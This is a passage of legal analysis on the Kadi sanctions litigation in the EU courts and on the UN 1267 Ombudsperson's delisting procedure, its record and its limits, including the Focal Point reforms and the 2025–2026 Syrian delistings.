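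The UN procedure would have failed any version of the doctrine, but it is less clear whether the Court would have deferred to a better one. Poiares Maduro had written in paragraph 54 that genuine judicial control by an independent UN tribunal might have released the Community from providing its own. The judges did not repeat this. In paragraph 322 they called immunity from review unjustified because the procedure "clearly" lacked the guarantees of judicial protection, which suggests that they might defer to a procedure with those guarantees. But in paragraph 316 they described their review as a constitutional guarantee that no international agreement may prejudice, and on that view no UN reform could replace it. The second reading fits the rest of the judgment better. It also gives the Security Council less reason to improve its procedure, whereas the German court had told the Community what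 it wanted.

The Court of Justice also had its own standing with national courts to protect when it refused to defer to the Security Council. *Solange II* and *Bosphorus* both rested on the assumption that it reviewed Community acts. If it had exempted some of them from review, constitutional courts could have resumed reviewing them. Poiares Maduro mentioned the risk in a note citing German, Czech, Italian, Hungarian and Polish rulings. He thought it very unlikely that some of these legal systems would exempt national measures that carry out UN resolutions, and warned that an exemption by the Court of Justice could cause difficulties for Community law in those systems.

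### Did the Court turn away from international law?

Most observers welcomed the ruling, but Gráinne de Búrca, an Irish scholar of European law, was a prominent exception. In the 2010 version of her article *The European Court of Justice and the International Legal Order After Kadi*, she described the Court's approach as "robustly pluralist", meaning that it treated European and international law as separate systems and settled their relationship on European terms. She saw this as a sharp departure from the Court's traditional embrace of international law.

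*The European Court of Justice and the International Legal Order after Kadi* (de Búrca, 2009) compared the judgment with *Medellín v. Texas*. In March 2008 the US Supreme Court had ruled in *Medellín* that Texas did not have to obey an International Court of Justice judgment about Mexicans on death row whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. Texas executed José Medellín four weeks before the *Kadi* ruling. De Búrca feared that the Court of Justice was sending a risky message to other courts that had to decide whether to enforce Security Council resolutions, and damaging the EU's image as a faithful supporter of international law.

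The international ruling would have given Medellín a further hearing that domestic law denied him, whereas Kadi needed European law to get a hearing that the UN denied him. De Búrca's objection holds despite this difference because it concerns the Court's method. The Court measured the regulation only against European principles, when it could also have pointed out that human rights are among the UN's own purposes, or that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a fair hearing. A judge in Nairobi or Islamabad could use such an argument, but not one based on the EC Treaty.

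Her historical claim is easier to dispute. In *International law as the law of the EU*, Eckes notes that critics had attacked the Court for restricting international law in a series of cases, including *Van Parys*, a 2005 ruling that prevented a Belgian banana importer from relying on a WTO decision against the Community. Together with the 1998 annulment, this criticism suggests that the Court already tended to give effect to international agreements only on the Community's own terms. The 2008 judgment was new in applying this approach to obligations under the UN Charter, which Article 103 places above other treaties.

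Any court, including one that cares little for fair hearings, can hold that its own constitution comes first. In July 2015 Russia's Constitutional Court claimed the power to refuse effect to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights that conflict with the Russian constitution. It cited, among other foreign precedents, a 2004 German ruling that Poiares Maduro had also cited. The danger of imitation is therefore real, but the Russian judges did not need *Kadi* to reach their result. A court that followed *Kadi* faithfully would also have to identify a fundamental right that the measure breached and give the government a chance to cure the breach, so the judgment is a poor justification for simple defiance.

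Isiksel (2010) defends the ruling as an act of civil disobedience, provoked by the Security Council's misapplication of the international order's own principles. The comparison partly fits, because someone who engages in civil disobedience breaks a rule openly while accepting the system behind it, and the judges affirmed the Security Council's primary responsibility for peace. But they never accused the Council of betraying the UN's principles, and the EU did not break the rule, since Kadi's money stayed frozen throughout. The judgment was closer to a warning that disobedience might follow. In 2005, the 1267 Committee's monitoring team had already advised that changes to the listing process might reduce the risk of adverse court rulings, and it mentioned the Court of Justice by name.

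The best defence of the judgment is that the alternatives that would have helped Kadi were more intrusive. If the judges had measured the listing against the UN's purposes, as de Búrca's criticism implies they should have, they would have been telling the Security Council how to read its own Charter. If they had found a breach of jus cogens, they would have declared that the resolution bound no one. They could not read the resolution narrowly, because it required a freeze on everyone the Committee had listed. Annulling the regulation left the UN listing intact and did not change the obligations of states outside the Union. The Court of First Instance had been deferential, but it had claimed the more far-reaching power to review the resolution itself against jus cogens.

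### A regulation that copies a list

This defence assumes that the Court can judge the regulation without judging the resolution. The Court of First Instance had denied that this was possible, because the Community had no say over the names on the sanctions list.

The lower court was right about the outcome, because a European judge who permanently removes Kadi's name requires the Community to do what the Security Council has forbidden. If Poiares Maduro was also right that member states could not replace the regulation with national freezes, the resolution would keep its primacy in international law but have no effect on Kadi's assets in twenty-seven countries.

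The distinction holds better for procedure, because the resolutions required a freeze but did not forbid the Community to tell Kadi why or to read his reply. The Commission did both in the autumn of 2008 and still carried out the listing. But before 2008 the Committee had given the Community no reasons that it could pass on, and the Commission could send summaries that October only because a Security Council resolution adopted in June had required the Committee to publish them.

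The hearing also leaves unclear what the Commission could have done if Kadi's letter of 10 November had convinced it that he was innocent. If it had to relist him anyway, the letter served only to prepare a lawsuit. If it could leave him off the list, it was reviewing the Committee's decision and was prepared to disobey it. The Court's demand for full review suggests that the Commission could leave him off, but the judges did not have to decide this in 2008, because they had found faults that the institutions could repair while still obeying the Security Council. If a court found the evidence against a listed man inadequate, the institutions could not comply with both the court and the Council.

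## The sanctions Ombudsperson: review inside the United Nations since 2010

The Security Council could avoid this conflict by examining complaints itself, so that a person the 1267 Committee had listed by mistake could get off the list without suing. It had taken a small step toward this before the 2008 judgment and took larger ones afterwards.

### From forwarding letters to recommending removal

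The Council took a small step in resolution 1730 of December 2006, which set up the Focal Point. This office sent each request for removal from a sanctions list to the governments concerned and the relevant sanctions committee, and told the applicant the result. It did not look into the case. If no committee member recommended removal, the request failed, and nobody had to explain why. Biersteker and van den Herik point out that the office could decide only whether a repeat request contained anything new.

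Resolution 1904, adopted on 17 December 2009, created the Ombudsperson for the 1267 list and left all other lists to the Focal Point. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian lawyer who had been a judge at the Yugoslav tribunal, took up the post in July 2010. Unlike the Focal Point, she could collect information from governments, question the petitioner and write a report for the Committee. But the report set out the main arguments without making a recommendation, and the Committee still removed names by consensus. One member could therefore keep a person on the list even if the case looked weak after Prost had examined it.

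Prost proposed changes before her mandate came up for renewal, and in June 2011 the Council adopted resolution 1989, which changed the voting rule. Since then, the Ombudsperson has recommended whether each petitioner should stay on the list. If the recommendation is to delist, the name comes off sixty days after the Committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree within that time to keep it on. This rule is called reverse consensus. Previously, a petitioner could leave the list only if every member consented.

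The one exception is that if the members disagree, any of them can have the question sent to the Security Council. The Council then has sixty days to decide, and the sanctions continue until it does. It would vote under its ordinary rules, so a permanent member could veto a resolution to remove the name. The wording does not make clear whether the sanctions would then end or continue.

The Council has renewed the office seven times. In resolution 2734 of June 2024 it extended the mandate by thirty-six months, to June 2027.

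### Did the courts cause the reforms?

Biersteker and van den Herik attribute the reforms largely to litigation. On their account, governments worried that the EU's highest court would order European states to stop carrying out a Chapter VII decision, and that states elsewhere would then feel less bound too.

The text and scope of resolution 1904 support the view that court challenges led the Council to create the Ombudsperson. In the preamble the Council took note of legal challenges to the sanctions. It confined the Ombudsperson to the 1267 list, which had produced nearly all the court challenges up to then. People on other sanctions lists, such as Congolese militia leaders, had the same claim to a hearing, but hardly any of them had gone to court. According to Biersteker and van den Herik, the Council wanted to deal with most of the lawsuits, cover the largest group of listed people, and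 keep the Ombudsperson away from conflicts where peace talks were under way. The timing is also consistent with this view. Resolution 1904 came fifteen months after the Court of Justice ruled for Kadi, and resolution 1989 came nine months after the General Court annulled his freeze a second time.

The Focal Point is harder to explain in this way. When the Council created it in 2006, the lower European court had ruled against everyone on the UN list whose case it had decided, including Kadi. The pending appeals may have worried some governments, and the Committee's monitoring team had warned in 2005 of adverse rulings. But there was also plenty of pressure from outside the courts. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, had called for fair and clear procedures in 2004, and world leaders repeated the call at their 2005 summit. A group of governments that now includes Switzerland, Sweden and Germany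 had been lobbying for them since 2005. The 2002 procedure, under which a listed person could petition his government, came before any judgment and followed the outcry in Sweden over the three Swedish citizens on the list.

Biersteker and van den Herik also have a stake in the argument, because they cite the threat of lawsuits as one reason the Council should give people on the other lists a better procedure. The Swiss foreign ministry paid for the research. Their explanation of the 2009 and 2011 reforms is still the most convincing one available. The courts probably account for the timing and narrow scope of both reforms, but the governments that had been asking for fair procedures already had the ideas ready.

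Lawsuits since 2010 are a rough test of whether the office satisfied people. Thirty-one court challenges to UN listings ended between 2010 and 2023. Seventeen of them, including all thirteen that have ended since 2017, concerned lists other than the 1267 list, such as those for Iran, Libya and North Korea. Biersteker and van den Herik see this as a sign that the Ombudsperson works, and report that some courts have declined to hear a case until the person has tried that office. It may also mean that fewer people on the 1267 list are challenging their listings by any route, as the Ombudsperson accepted only one new petition in the year to March 2025.

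### One petition from filing to decision

Richard Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia (European Sanctions, *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed*, 2022), held the post from 2022 to 2025. In June 2023 he took up the petition of Yassine Chekkouri, a Moroccan whom the Committee had listed in 2002. The table compares Chekkouri's case with case 106, whose petitioner remains anonymous because the petition failed. The dates come from the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024).

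| Step | Time limit | Chekkouri (delisted) | Case 106 (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition goes to the Committee | Starts the clock | 23 June 2023 | 26 May 2023 |
| Information gathering ends | Four months, or six if extended | 23 December 2023 | 26 November 2023 |
| Dialogue ends and the report goes to the Committee | Two months, or four if extended | 23 April 2024 | 26 March 2024 |
| Ombudsperson presents the report | After translation | 21 June 2024 | 5 July 2024 |
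| Outcome | Sixty days if he recommends delisting | 23 August 2024 | 5 July 2024 |
| Petitioner receives the reasons | | 6 September 2024 | 18 July 2024 |

During information gathering, the Ombudsperson writes to the Committee's members, the government that proposed the listing, the petitioner's states of nationality and residence, and any other government that may have relevant information. He asks them for substantive information and supporting documents. He also consults the Monitoring Team, the group of experts that advises the Committee. He can shorten this phase if the governments that proposed the listing do not oppose removal, but it lasted the full six months for all six petitions for which it ended between November 2023 and August 2024.

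In the dialogue phase the Ombudsperson presents what he has learned to the petitioner and hears the answers. He normally travels to meet the petitioner, because he regards a personal interview as critical for judging credibility and state of mind, and he often meets the local authorities on the same trip. In one recent case, however, Malanjum could not safely contact the petitioner directly, so he spoke to a relative and a lawyer who had filed the petition on the petitioner's behalf.

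The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report, in which he analyses the information and recommends keeping or removing the name. The report is translated into the six official UN languages, and he presents it to the Committee in person. Since June 2024 he has also sent it at once to the government that proposed the listing, to the petitioner's own government and to any others that gave him information. Representatives of these governments may attend his presentation and speak after it, but they do not take part in the Committee's deliberations.

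Chekkouri's petition took more than fourteen months, a long time to go without the use of a bank account. But Kadi waited almost seven years for his first favourable judgment in Luxembourg, and that judgment did not unfreeze his money.

### The test, and what the petitioner learns

Prost had to choose a standard of proof, because the Council had not given her one. She decided against the criminal standard, since sanctions are meant to prevent terrorism rather than punish, but she wanted more than suspicion. Her test, which her successors have kept, is whether there is enough information to provide a "reasonable and credible" basis for the listing.

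The Ombudsperson considers whether a listing is justified now. Malanjum explained in his 2024 report that he did not review the Committee's original decision or make assumptions about what its members had seen at the time. He relied only on information he had gathered himself. National court findings did not bind him, though he studied the evidence behind them. On the evidence, he could conclude either that the petitioner had never had any link to al-Qaida or that a real link had ended.

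Lionel Dumont was probably delisted because Malanjum accepted that he had changed, not because of doubts about his past. Dumont, a Frenchman, had fought in Bosnia and joined a gang of armed robbers in Roubaix, and French courts gave him a long prison sentence. The Committee listed him in 2003 and removed him in February 2025 after Malanjum's report. The report is confidential, so outsiders can only guess at its reasoning.

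A test of present circumstances is fair to people who have changed, but it is less satisfying for someone who was innocent all along, because nobody declares that the Committee made a mistake. A press release announces his delisting, but he gets no compensation. Banks may still treat him as a risk, which is why Biersteker and van den Herik think people need legal help even after delisting.

During the procedure the petitioner sees the narrative summary of his listing and any other information the Ombudsperson is free to share with him. He does not see the comprehensive report before the Committee decides. Until 2024 he received only a summary of it, but under resolution 2734 he receives the report itself, redacted for security reasons, whether or not his petition succeeds. Malanjum called the reasons for a recommendation "a sine qua non of due process".

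It is an improvement, but the petitioner first reads the full reasoning when he can no longer respond to it in the same case. *For Future Petitioners*, the guidance from the UN Office of the Ombudsperson, rules out any appeal or reconsideration. He can submit a new petition if he has relevant additional information, and the letter explaining the refusal may indicate what would help. In the six months to March 2025, Malanjum returned one repeat petition because it lacked such information.

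A repeat petitioner may face other obstacles. The narrative summary can still contain points that proved weak in the previous investigation, and Malanjum repeatedly asked that these summaries reflect his reports. The Council's permanent members have access to the earlier reports on the same person, but its elected members and the petitioner's own government may not.

### Secret files and silent governments

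The quality of a report depends on what governments disclose. The UN has 193 member states, and by March 2025 the office had 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, plus one ad hoc. An arrangement saves time once a petition is under way, because it settles in advance how the Ombudsperson will protect secret material and how much of it may appear in the report, but it does not oblige a government to disclose anything.

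Some governments do not reply to the Ombudsperson. In the two cases that ended between the end of March and late September 2024, seven states did not reply to Malanjum. He also received seventeen submissions with information in that period. Replies from governments that had proposed listings ranged from a detailed account to a bare statement of position. Four states wrote that they had nothing to share. He also noted that the Monitoring Team had not supplied much on the four petitions then pending. The response from states improved in the next half-year, when only one did not reply in three completed cases.

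Malanjum held that once a listed person has given an explanation, the governments that want to keep him on the list must provide information to counter it, going beyond the narrative summary or at least showing why the summary is still valid. A government that withholds its information therefore risks losing the listing. This puts petitioners in a much better position than Kadi was in 2005, when the judges in Luxembourg accepted that he might never see the evidence and did not look at it themselves. But a government's silence can also hurt a petitioner, because that government may be the only one that knows he was in prison at the relevant time, and the Ombudsperson has no power to make it disclose this.

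### The record

By 26 September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions since its creation and fully processed 102, of which 71 succeeded and 31 failed. By 28 March 2025, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025), it had accepted 112 and processed 105, of which 72 succeeded and 33 failed. The successful petitions removed 67 people and 28 entities from the sanctions list, plus one entity that was only an alias of another. The Committee removed four more people before their cases were complete, and one petitioner withdrew. The petitioner had a lawyer in 64 of the 112 cases.

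The success rate has fallen sharply, as a comparison with earlier totals from the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2017, 2021) shows, although the overall rate of 69 per cent looks impressive for a procedure with secret evidence.

| Date of report | Petitions decided | Granted | Refused | Granted since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 73 | 57 | 16 | |
| Early 2021 | 84 | 62 | 22 | 5 of 11 |
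| September 2024 | 102 | 71 | 31 | 9 of 18 |
| March 2025 | 105 | 72 | 33 | 1 of 3 |

Until August 2017 nearly four petitions in five succeeded. Since then slightly less than half have (15 of 32). The early petitioners included many people whom the Committee had listed hastily after September 2001, often on little evidence, and the strongest cases for removal presumably went first. Later petitioners include people trying again after a refusal. Later Ombudspersons may also have applied the test more strictly, or governments may have learned to defend their listings better. Without access to the reports, nobody outside the procedure can tell these explanations apart.

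The small number of petitions may be a bigger problem. About 340 names were on the 1267 list in 2025, yet no new petition arrived between the end of March and late September 2024. Malanjum thought that many listed people, and sometimes their governments, did not know his office existed. He held meetings in South-East Asia, which earlier publicity had neglected, and published a booklet.

Some listed people are in hiding or at war and do not intend to petition, and others are dead. On 21 May 2026 the Committee removed seven names, and the UN (2026) described several of the people as reportedly deceased. One was an al-Qaida courier whom a drone had reportedly killed in October 2012, seven months after he was listed, and another was born in 1930.

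### Has the Committee ever overridden a recommendation to delist?

Biersteker and van den Herik state that it has not, and so they call the Ombudsperson's procedure an effective remedy in fact, though not in law. The office's authority depends heavily on this claim.

The published totals cannot confirm it, because they count outcomes and not recommendations. The dates of recent cases are more helpful. The Committee refused cases 106, 108 and 111 on the same day Malanjum presented his reports, as one would expect if he had recommended keeping the names. If he had recommended removal, fifteen governments would have had to agree at a single meeting to reject a report they had just heard. Chekkouri's name came off sixty-three days after the presentation and Dumont's after exactly sixty, so the members seem to have let the sixty-day period run out. Malanjum described the outcomes of all five cases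 as following his review and recommendation. He complained in his reports about slow translations and a cancelled trip, so he would very likely have mentioned an override.

The unbroken record at the last stage does not rule out pressure at an earlier stage. In 2024 Malanjum found it necessary to write that governments should not "attempt to influence or coax" him towards an outcome, though he did not say that any had succeeded. The rule has also not faced its hardest test, a recommendation to delist someone whom a permanent member badly wants to keep on the list.

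### A reviewer on a consultant's contract

The Council has told the Ombudsperson to take no instructions from any government, but the terms of employment do not support this independence. The Ombudsperson works as a consultant on a contract that depends on approval of the budget, and in early 2025 the UN could not guarantee the money for longer periods. There is no deputy, and the post stood empty for almost a year after Catherine Marchi-Uhel, Prost's successor, left in August 2017. Malanjum resigned on 4 March 2025 with effect from 1 October, explaining that the long notice was meant to give the UN time to avoid another gap.

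He gave the Secretariat some credit for increasingly letting him manage his staff as he saw fit. In resolution 2734, the Council also asked the Secretariat to strengthen the office further. Malanjum thought these steps had not changed the structural problem. The outcomes, at least, show no sign of timidity, because each of the 72 successful petitions undid a decision of the Council or its Committee. But Prost could be bold partly because the European courts were watching the new procedure closely. An Ombudsperson who has a short contract and receives less outside attention has more reason to be careful.

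The UN's shortage of cash has done more visible damage. In one case Malanjum had to cancel a trip to interview the petitioner and a character witness because there was no money for it. The Committee allowed two extra months, the petitioner agreed, and the trip went ahead. Malanjum did not think the postponement had made the procedure unfair, but he warned that it must not become a precedent. Slow translation has also delayed both the acceptance of petitions and the Committee's decisions.

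Secrecy is harder to fix, because it protects the flow of information the procedure depends on. At a public meeting in September 2024, one government suggested publishing the comprehensive reports on people who had been removed from the list. Malanjum was sympathetic and proposed publishing them with sensitive passages removed, but he also feared that governments would tell him less if they expected it to be published. His concern has some merit, but under the present arrangement outsiders cannot check whether similar cases have similar outcomes, and new petitioners cannot learn from the reasoning in old cases.

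### People on the other lists

Most people under UN sanctions are on lists the Ombudsperson does not cover and can apply only to the Focal Point. Until 2024 that office did little more than forward their letters, and politics often decided the outcome. The UN (2024) recorded in its Focal Point statistics that one applicant was removed from a list because a government had requested it while the person's own request was still pending. Two others were freed from the measures when the Council ended the sanctions.

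The case of Aisha Qadhafi, the daughter of Libya's former ruler, illustrates an applicant's need for government support. In April 2021 a European Union court annulled the Union's travel restrictions on her, and the Union lost its appeal, but her UN listing did not change. She applied through the Focal Point with the Libyan government's support, and in October 2023 the Libya sanctions committee lifted her travel ban. Her assets remain frozen.

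At an informal discussion among some Council members in April 2022, most of those present wanted to extend the Ombudsperson's mandate to every list. When the Council imposed new sanctions on Haiti later that year, it said it intended to consider doing so for the people it would list there. Instead, in July 2024 it adopted resolution 2744, which strengthens the Focal Point. The Focal Point now spends up to four months gathering information and two months in dialogue with the petitioner, then sends the relevant committee a confidential report. It may set out the main arguments but may not make a recommendation, and there is no reverse consensus. Prost had roughly the same powers as Ombudsperson in 2010.

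Biersteker and van den Herik suggest that a skilful Focal Point could write reports whose reasoning implies a conclusion without stating it. They also warn that governments may come to treat the weaker Focal Point procedure as normal, because it covers fourteen lists and the Ombudsperson's only one. When they wrote their article, which a journal accepted in January 2026, disagreement among the permanent members had prevented the appointment of a new Focal Point, leaving the procedure even weaker than the resolution promised.

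Defenders of the distinction usually argue that sanctions in a civil war are a bargaining tool, and that an official who removes a warlord from the list for lack of evidence might spoil a negotiation. This argument has some force where the listing is meant to push a known commander towards a peace deal, but none in a case of mistaken identity.

### Syria: delisting by political decision

The Council can also remove people from the 1267 list without asking the Ombudsperson, as it did for Ahmed al-Sharaa while he was president of Syria. He had been listed under his wartime name, Abu Mohammed al-Jawlani, as the leader of the Nusra Front, al-Qaida's Syrian branch. He announced a break with al-Qaida in 2016, and the group later became Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham. In December 2024 it led the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and al-Sharaa became president.

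On 6 November 2025 the Council removed al-Sharaa and his interior minister, Anas Khattab, in resolution 2799. Fourteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Delegates wanted to "lift all obstacles" to the country's economic recovery, according to *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*, from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board. Al-Sharaa visited the White House four days later. The decision to act in the Council rather than the Committee was probably deliberate. China was worried about Uyghur fighters in Syria, and its objection alone would have blocked the removal in the Committee, whereas an abstention in the Council does not.

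Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham itself came off the list on 27 February 2026, this time by decision of the Committee. Skai's *ΟΗΕ*, a Greek news report, explains that the Syrian government had asked for the removal and that no member objected or asked to refer the matter to the Council. The UN's announcement reprinted the group's list entry, in which the Committee still described it as aligned with al-Qaida and engaged in terrorism. Unlike the UN's notice of Dumont's removal, which Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) reproduces, the announcement does not mention a request through the Ombudsperson or a comprehensive report by that office.

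The Council did not have to ask whether a reasonable and credible basis for these listings remained. Al-Sharaa might well have been delisted under that test, given his break with al-Qaida and his government's cooperation against ISIL, but the Council removed him because it wanted to deal with the new Syria. That reason is legitimate, because sanctions are a means of restoring peace, and a body that can impose them for political reasons must be able to lift them for political reasons too. It is nonetheless unfair that the commander of a listed organisation left the list in a single vote after winning a war, while Chekkouri, with no army and no government to speak for him, needed fourteen months and a personal assessment of his credibility.

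One advantage of the political route over the Ombudsperson's is that the reasons are partly public. Anyone can read resolution 2799 and the accompanying speeches, but only governments and the petitioner can read why Dumont's name came off. The removal of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham may also lead to more petitions to the Ombudsperson, because people the Committee listed for financing or fighting for the Nusra Front can now ask what basis remains for keeping them on the list when the organisation they supported is no longer on it.

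## Kadi, 2010–2013: how closely a court must look at the evidence

Kadi's second case challenged the regulation that had put him back on the European list. In his first case he had complained that nobody in Europe would tell him the accusations against him. Now he had a narrative summary of them, about a page long, and he maintained that it was wrong. The judges had to decide how far they could examine the evidence behind the summary, which the 1267 Committee had drawn from secret files. They also had to decide whether the Ombudsperson's office could take the place of a court, when Kimberly Prost had been Ombudsperson for less than three months.

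### The General Court follows a ruling it doubts

On 30 September 2010 the General Court annulled the new freeze. The Court of Justice had overturned the General Court's 2005 judgment against Kadi in 2008. The General Court's press release, *The General Court annuls the regulation freezing Yassin Abdullah Kadi’s funds* (2010), mentions doubts "in legal circles" about whether the 2008 ruling was consistent with international law and the European treaties. The judges thought these criticisms had some foundation, but left it to the Court of Justice to answer them.

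The Commission argued that the judges should ask only whether Kadi had been able to comment and whether its assessment of his comments was unreasonable or manifestly wrong. The judges called this a "simulacrum" of review, which would have returned them to their own discredited approach of 2005. They read the 2008 ruling as requiring them to examine, at least indirectly, the Committee's assessment and the evidence behind it. They took the standard from their 2006 judgment on an Iranian opposition group, in which they had asked whether the evidence was accurate, reliable and consistent, and had refused to let secrecy prevent this review.

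They held that this had to remain so, at least as long as the UN's own procedure clearly failed to offer effective judicial protection. Their view did not change with the arrival of the Ombudsperson, who could not yet recommend removal. The state that had proposed a listing still decided what the listed person could learn.

By this standard, the Commission had respected Kadi's rights "only in the most formal and superficial sense". He had sent it documents showing that the Swiss, Turkish and Albanian authorities had dropped criminal investigations against him, and had asked for the evidence behind the summary. The Commission did not answer his points until ten days after it had relisted him, when it said that criminal cases have a different standard of proof and that reasonable grounds for suspicion were enough for a freeze. It could not have sent him the evidence, because the UN had given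 it only the summary.

The judges also asked whether a freeze that had lasted nearly ten years could still count as a temporary precaution. Four weeks later, the legal service of the Council of the European Union told the member states' ambassadors, in *Judgment of the EU General Court in Case T-85/09 KADI II* (2010), that the General Court had chosen to interpret the 2008 ruling broadly. The word "full" in that ruling supported the broad reading, and the judges had little reason to guess at exceptions that the Court of Justice had not mentioned, though one could suspect them of following a ruling they disliked to its most awkward conclusion to make the higher court reconsider it.

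The Commission, the EU Council and Britain appealed, with the support of thirteen other governments. Kadi's money stayed frozen in the meantime, because a General Court judgment that annuls a regulation takes effect only when the time for an appeal has run out or the appeal has failed.

### The UN delists Kadi eleven days before the hearing

Kadi had also petitioned the Ombudsperson. On 5 October 2012, after considering Prost's report, the Committee delisted him, and the Commission then took his name off the European list. The freeze had therefore ended by 16 October, when thirteen judges of the Court of Justice heard the three appellants defend it.

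The case continued after Kadi's delisting because annulling a measure erases it from the start, whereas delisting only ends it. The Court explained that annulment may restore a person's reputation or make some amends for the harm done to it. In March 2013 Courthouse News, an American legal news service, still introduced Kadi as "a known associate of Osama bin Laden". The institutions also wanted a ruling, since other people on the list could rely on the 2010 judgment.

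None of the Luxembourg judgments released Kadi's money. The Commission had renewed the freeze before the 2008 annulment took effect, the appeal suspended the 2010 annulment, and by the time of the 2013 judgment the freeze had already ended. It ended through the Ombudsperson's procedure, which the General Court had found inadequate.

That outcome suited the governments' argument that the UN could now correct its own mistakes. It does not show that the Committee had made a mistake, because Prost judged only whether the listing was still justified in 2012. The judges in Luxembourg had to decide whether there had been a sufficient basis in November 2008.

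### Bot's argument for a light review

Yves Bot, the advocate general in the appeal, agreed in *Opinion of Advocate General Bot* (2013) that European judges could review the regulation. He wanted them to be strict about procedure, requiring the Commission to give Kadi specific reasons and study his answer scrupulously. On the facts, however, he thought they should intervene only if the Commission had made a manifest error.

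Bot began with the wording of the 2008 ruling, which required "in principle the full review" of such regulations. He thought that "in principle" must allow exceptions, and that terrorism was an obvious one. That wording is weak support for an exception covering the same kind of measure the ruling was about.

Bot's other arguments are stronger. He wrote that a listing is partly a strategic choice, because the Security Council decides which organisations and regions to concentrate on as the threat changes. The Charter gives the Council that task, and in his view the European Union should not become a court of appeal from the Committee. He argued that money reaches terrorists through hidden channels, so prevention has to begin well before anyone can prove a crime. He also argued that the UN's procedure had improved so much since 2008, above all through the Ombudsperson, that judges could presume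 the Committee had enough evidence unless the listed person produced something that exposed a flagrant mistake. The Ombudsperson herself, he noted, traced the creation of her office to the 2008 ruling, and he thought it would be paradoxical for the Court to ignore a reform it had helped bring about.

This presumption is weak because Kadi's listing had not gone through the improved procedure. The Committee had listed him at the request of the United States and sent him its reasons only seven years later. It removed him from the list after he went through the improved procedure.

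Strict procedure cannot make up for this either. Under Bot's scheme the Commission must examine a listed person's answers with care, but it does not have to obtain the evidence they dispute. It would have an accusation and a denial, and no way to choose between them. Bot found no manifest error in the case against Kadi and proposed that the Court uphold the freeze.

### The test of 18 July 2013

In *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the appeals and refused to reconsider its 2008 ruling. It also set out duties for both the authority that lists a person and the judges who review the listing.

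The authority must send the person at least the UN's summary of reasons, let him comment, and examine "carefully and impartially" whether the reasons are well founded in light of his comments. If he is already on the list, the authority must do all this before deciding to keep him there. If his comments raise doubts, the authority must consider whether to ask the Committee, and through it the state that proposed the listing, for more information. The authority's own statement of reasons must be individual, specific and concrete.

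If the person sues, the judges must make sure that the decision rests on a "sufficiently solid factual basis" (paragraph 119). They must verify the allegations, not just ask whether the reasons sound plausible. The listing stands if at least one reason is substantiated and sufficient by itself to support it, even if all the others fail. Otherwise, the judges annul the listing.

Under paragraph 121, the authority bears the burden of proof, so the listed person does not have to disprove its reasons. The judges ask the authority for evidence where they need it. It must produce enough to support the reasons it relies on, but not all the information on which the summary is based. If it produces nothing, the judges decide on the material they have, which in Kadi's case was the summary, his comments and documents, and the Commission's reply. They disregard any reason that this material does not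 show to be well founded.

The Court did not specify how probable an allegation must be. It accepted that a listing may rest on suspicion if judges can determine whether the suspicion is justified. The test is therefore less demanding than proof of a crime, and probably close to the Ombudsperson's standard of a reasonable and credible basis. Its main advantage for a listed person is that a court applies it and can annul the listing.

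The Court also found two errors in the General Court's 2010 judgment. The Commission had not violated Kadi's rights merely by failing to show him evidence it did not have, and the General Court should have examined each allegation separately before calling the summary vague. Since the 2013 judgment, EU courts do not annul a listing simply because the UN or the US government has not shared the evidence, but they do annul it if, without that evidence, they cannot find any of the stated reasons well founded. For a person who can answer the accusations in detail, the result is much the same as if the missing evidence were enough to annul the listing.

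It is less clear what happens to a listed person who cannot rebut the allegations in detail. In its conclusion the Court stressed that proof was lacking "in the face of detailed rebuttals". Kadi could afford to send auditors' reports and his charity's founding documents. A poorer person might offer only a bare denial. That person would not bear the burden of proof, but the judges did not say whether a specific summary of reasons would prevail over the denial.

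European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), a comment written that month, described the approach as consistent with the Court's rulings on the EU's own sanctions, such as those against Iran, but likely to be more controversial for names the UN had chosen. This is because the EU Council can collect evidence before it picks a name itself, whereas for the 1267 list the proposing government has the evidence and is not obliged to explain its proposal to the EU.

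### Five allegations against Kadi

The Court applied this test to each allegation in the summary. The table shows what each side offered. Two of the men named in the table, Chafiq Ayadi and Wa'el Julaidan, were on the 1267 list by the end of 2002.

| Allegation | Specific enough? | Kadi's answer | Commission's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadi's charity, the Muwafaq Foundation, worked under a forerunner of al-Qaida and joined al-Qaida in 2001 | Yes | It did only relief work and had closed by 1998 at the latest | An inactive foundation could still have joined | No evidence of the links |
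| In 1992 he hired Ayadi, who had agreements with bin Laden, on Julaidan's recommendation | Yes | He hired Ayadi for refugee work and had no reason to suspect either man | The three belonged to one network | Too old to justify a freeze in 2008 |
| In 1995 an Egyptian militant leader, Talad Fuad Kassem, said that the foundation supported fighters in Bosnia | Yes | He did not know Kassem and had given no such support | The statement was partial corroboration | No evidence that the statement was accurate |
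| Plotters "may have" planned an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia at a Sarajevo bank in which he held shares | Yes | It was a commercial investment, and auditors had found no link to terrorism | The claim was partial corroboration | No evidence of the meetings |
| His firms in Albania passed money to extremists, and bin Laden funded some of them | No | | | No firms, dates or extremists named |

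The Court thus found four of the five allegations specific enough for Kadi to answer, including the one about the bank, which the General Court had considered too vague. Bot had thought even the Albanian allegation precise enough. However, the Commission had produced no evidence for the allegations about the charity, Kassem's statement and the bank. In two of its replies, it used unproved claims to corroborate each other.

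The hiring of Ayadi was different because Kadi admitted it. The judges thought it conceivable that this, together with the two men's alleged ties to bin Laden, had been enough to list him in 2002, but found that it was not enough to keep him listed in 2008. Yet the appointment was already ten years old in 2002, and the judges did not explain why six more years made the difference. They may have meant that an authority can act on thin evidence in an emergency but must find better evidence to continue. That would be a sensible rule, though it means that a person can lose the use of his money for years because of one past hire.

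### Evidence that only the judge sees

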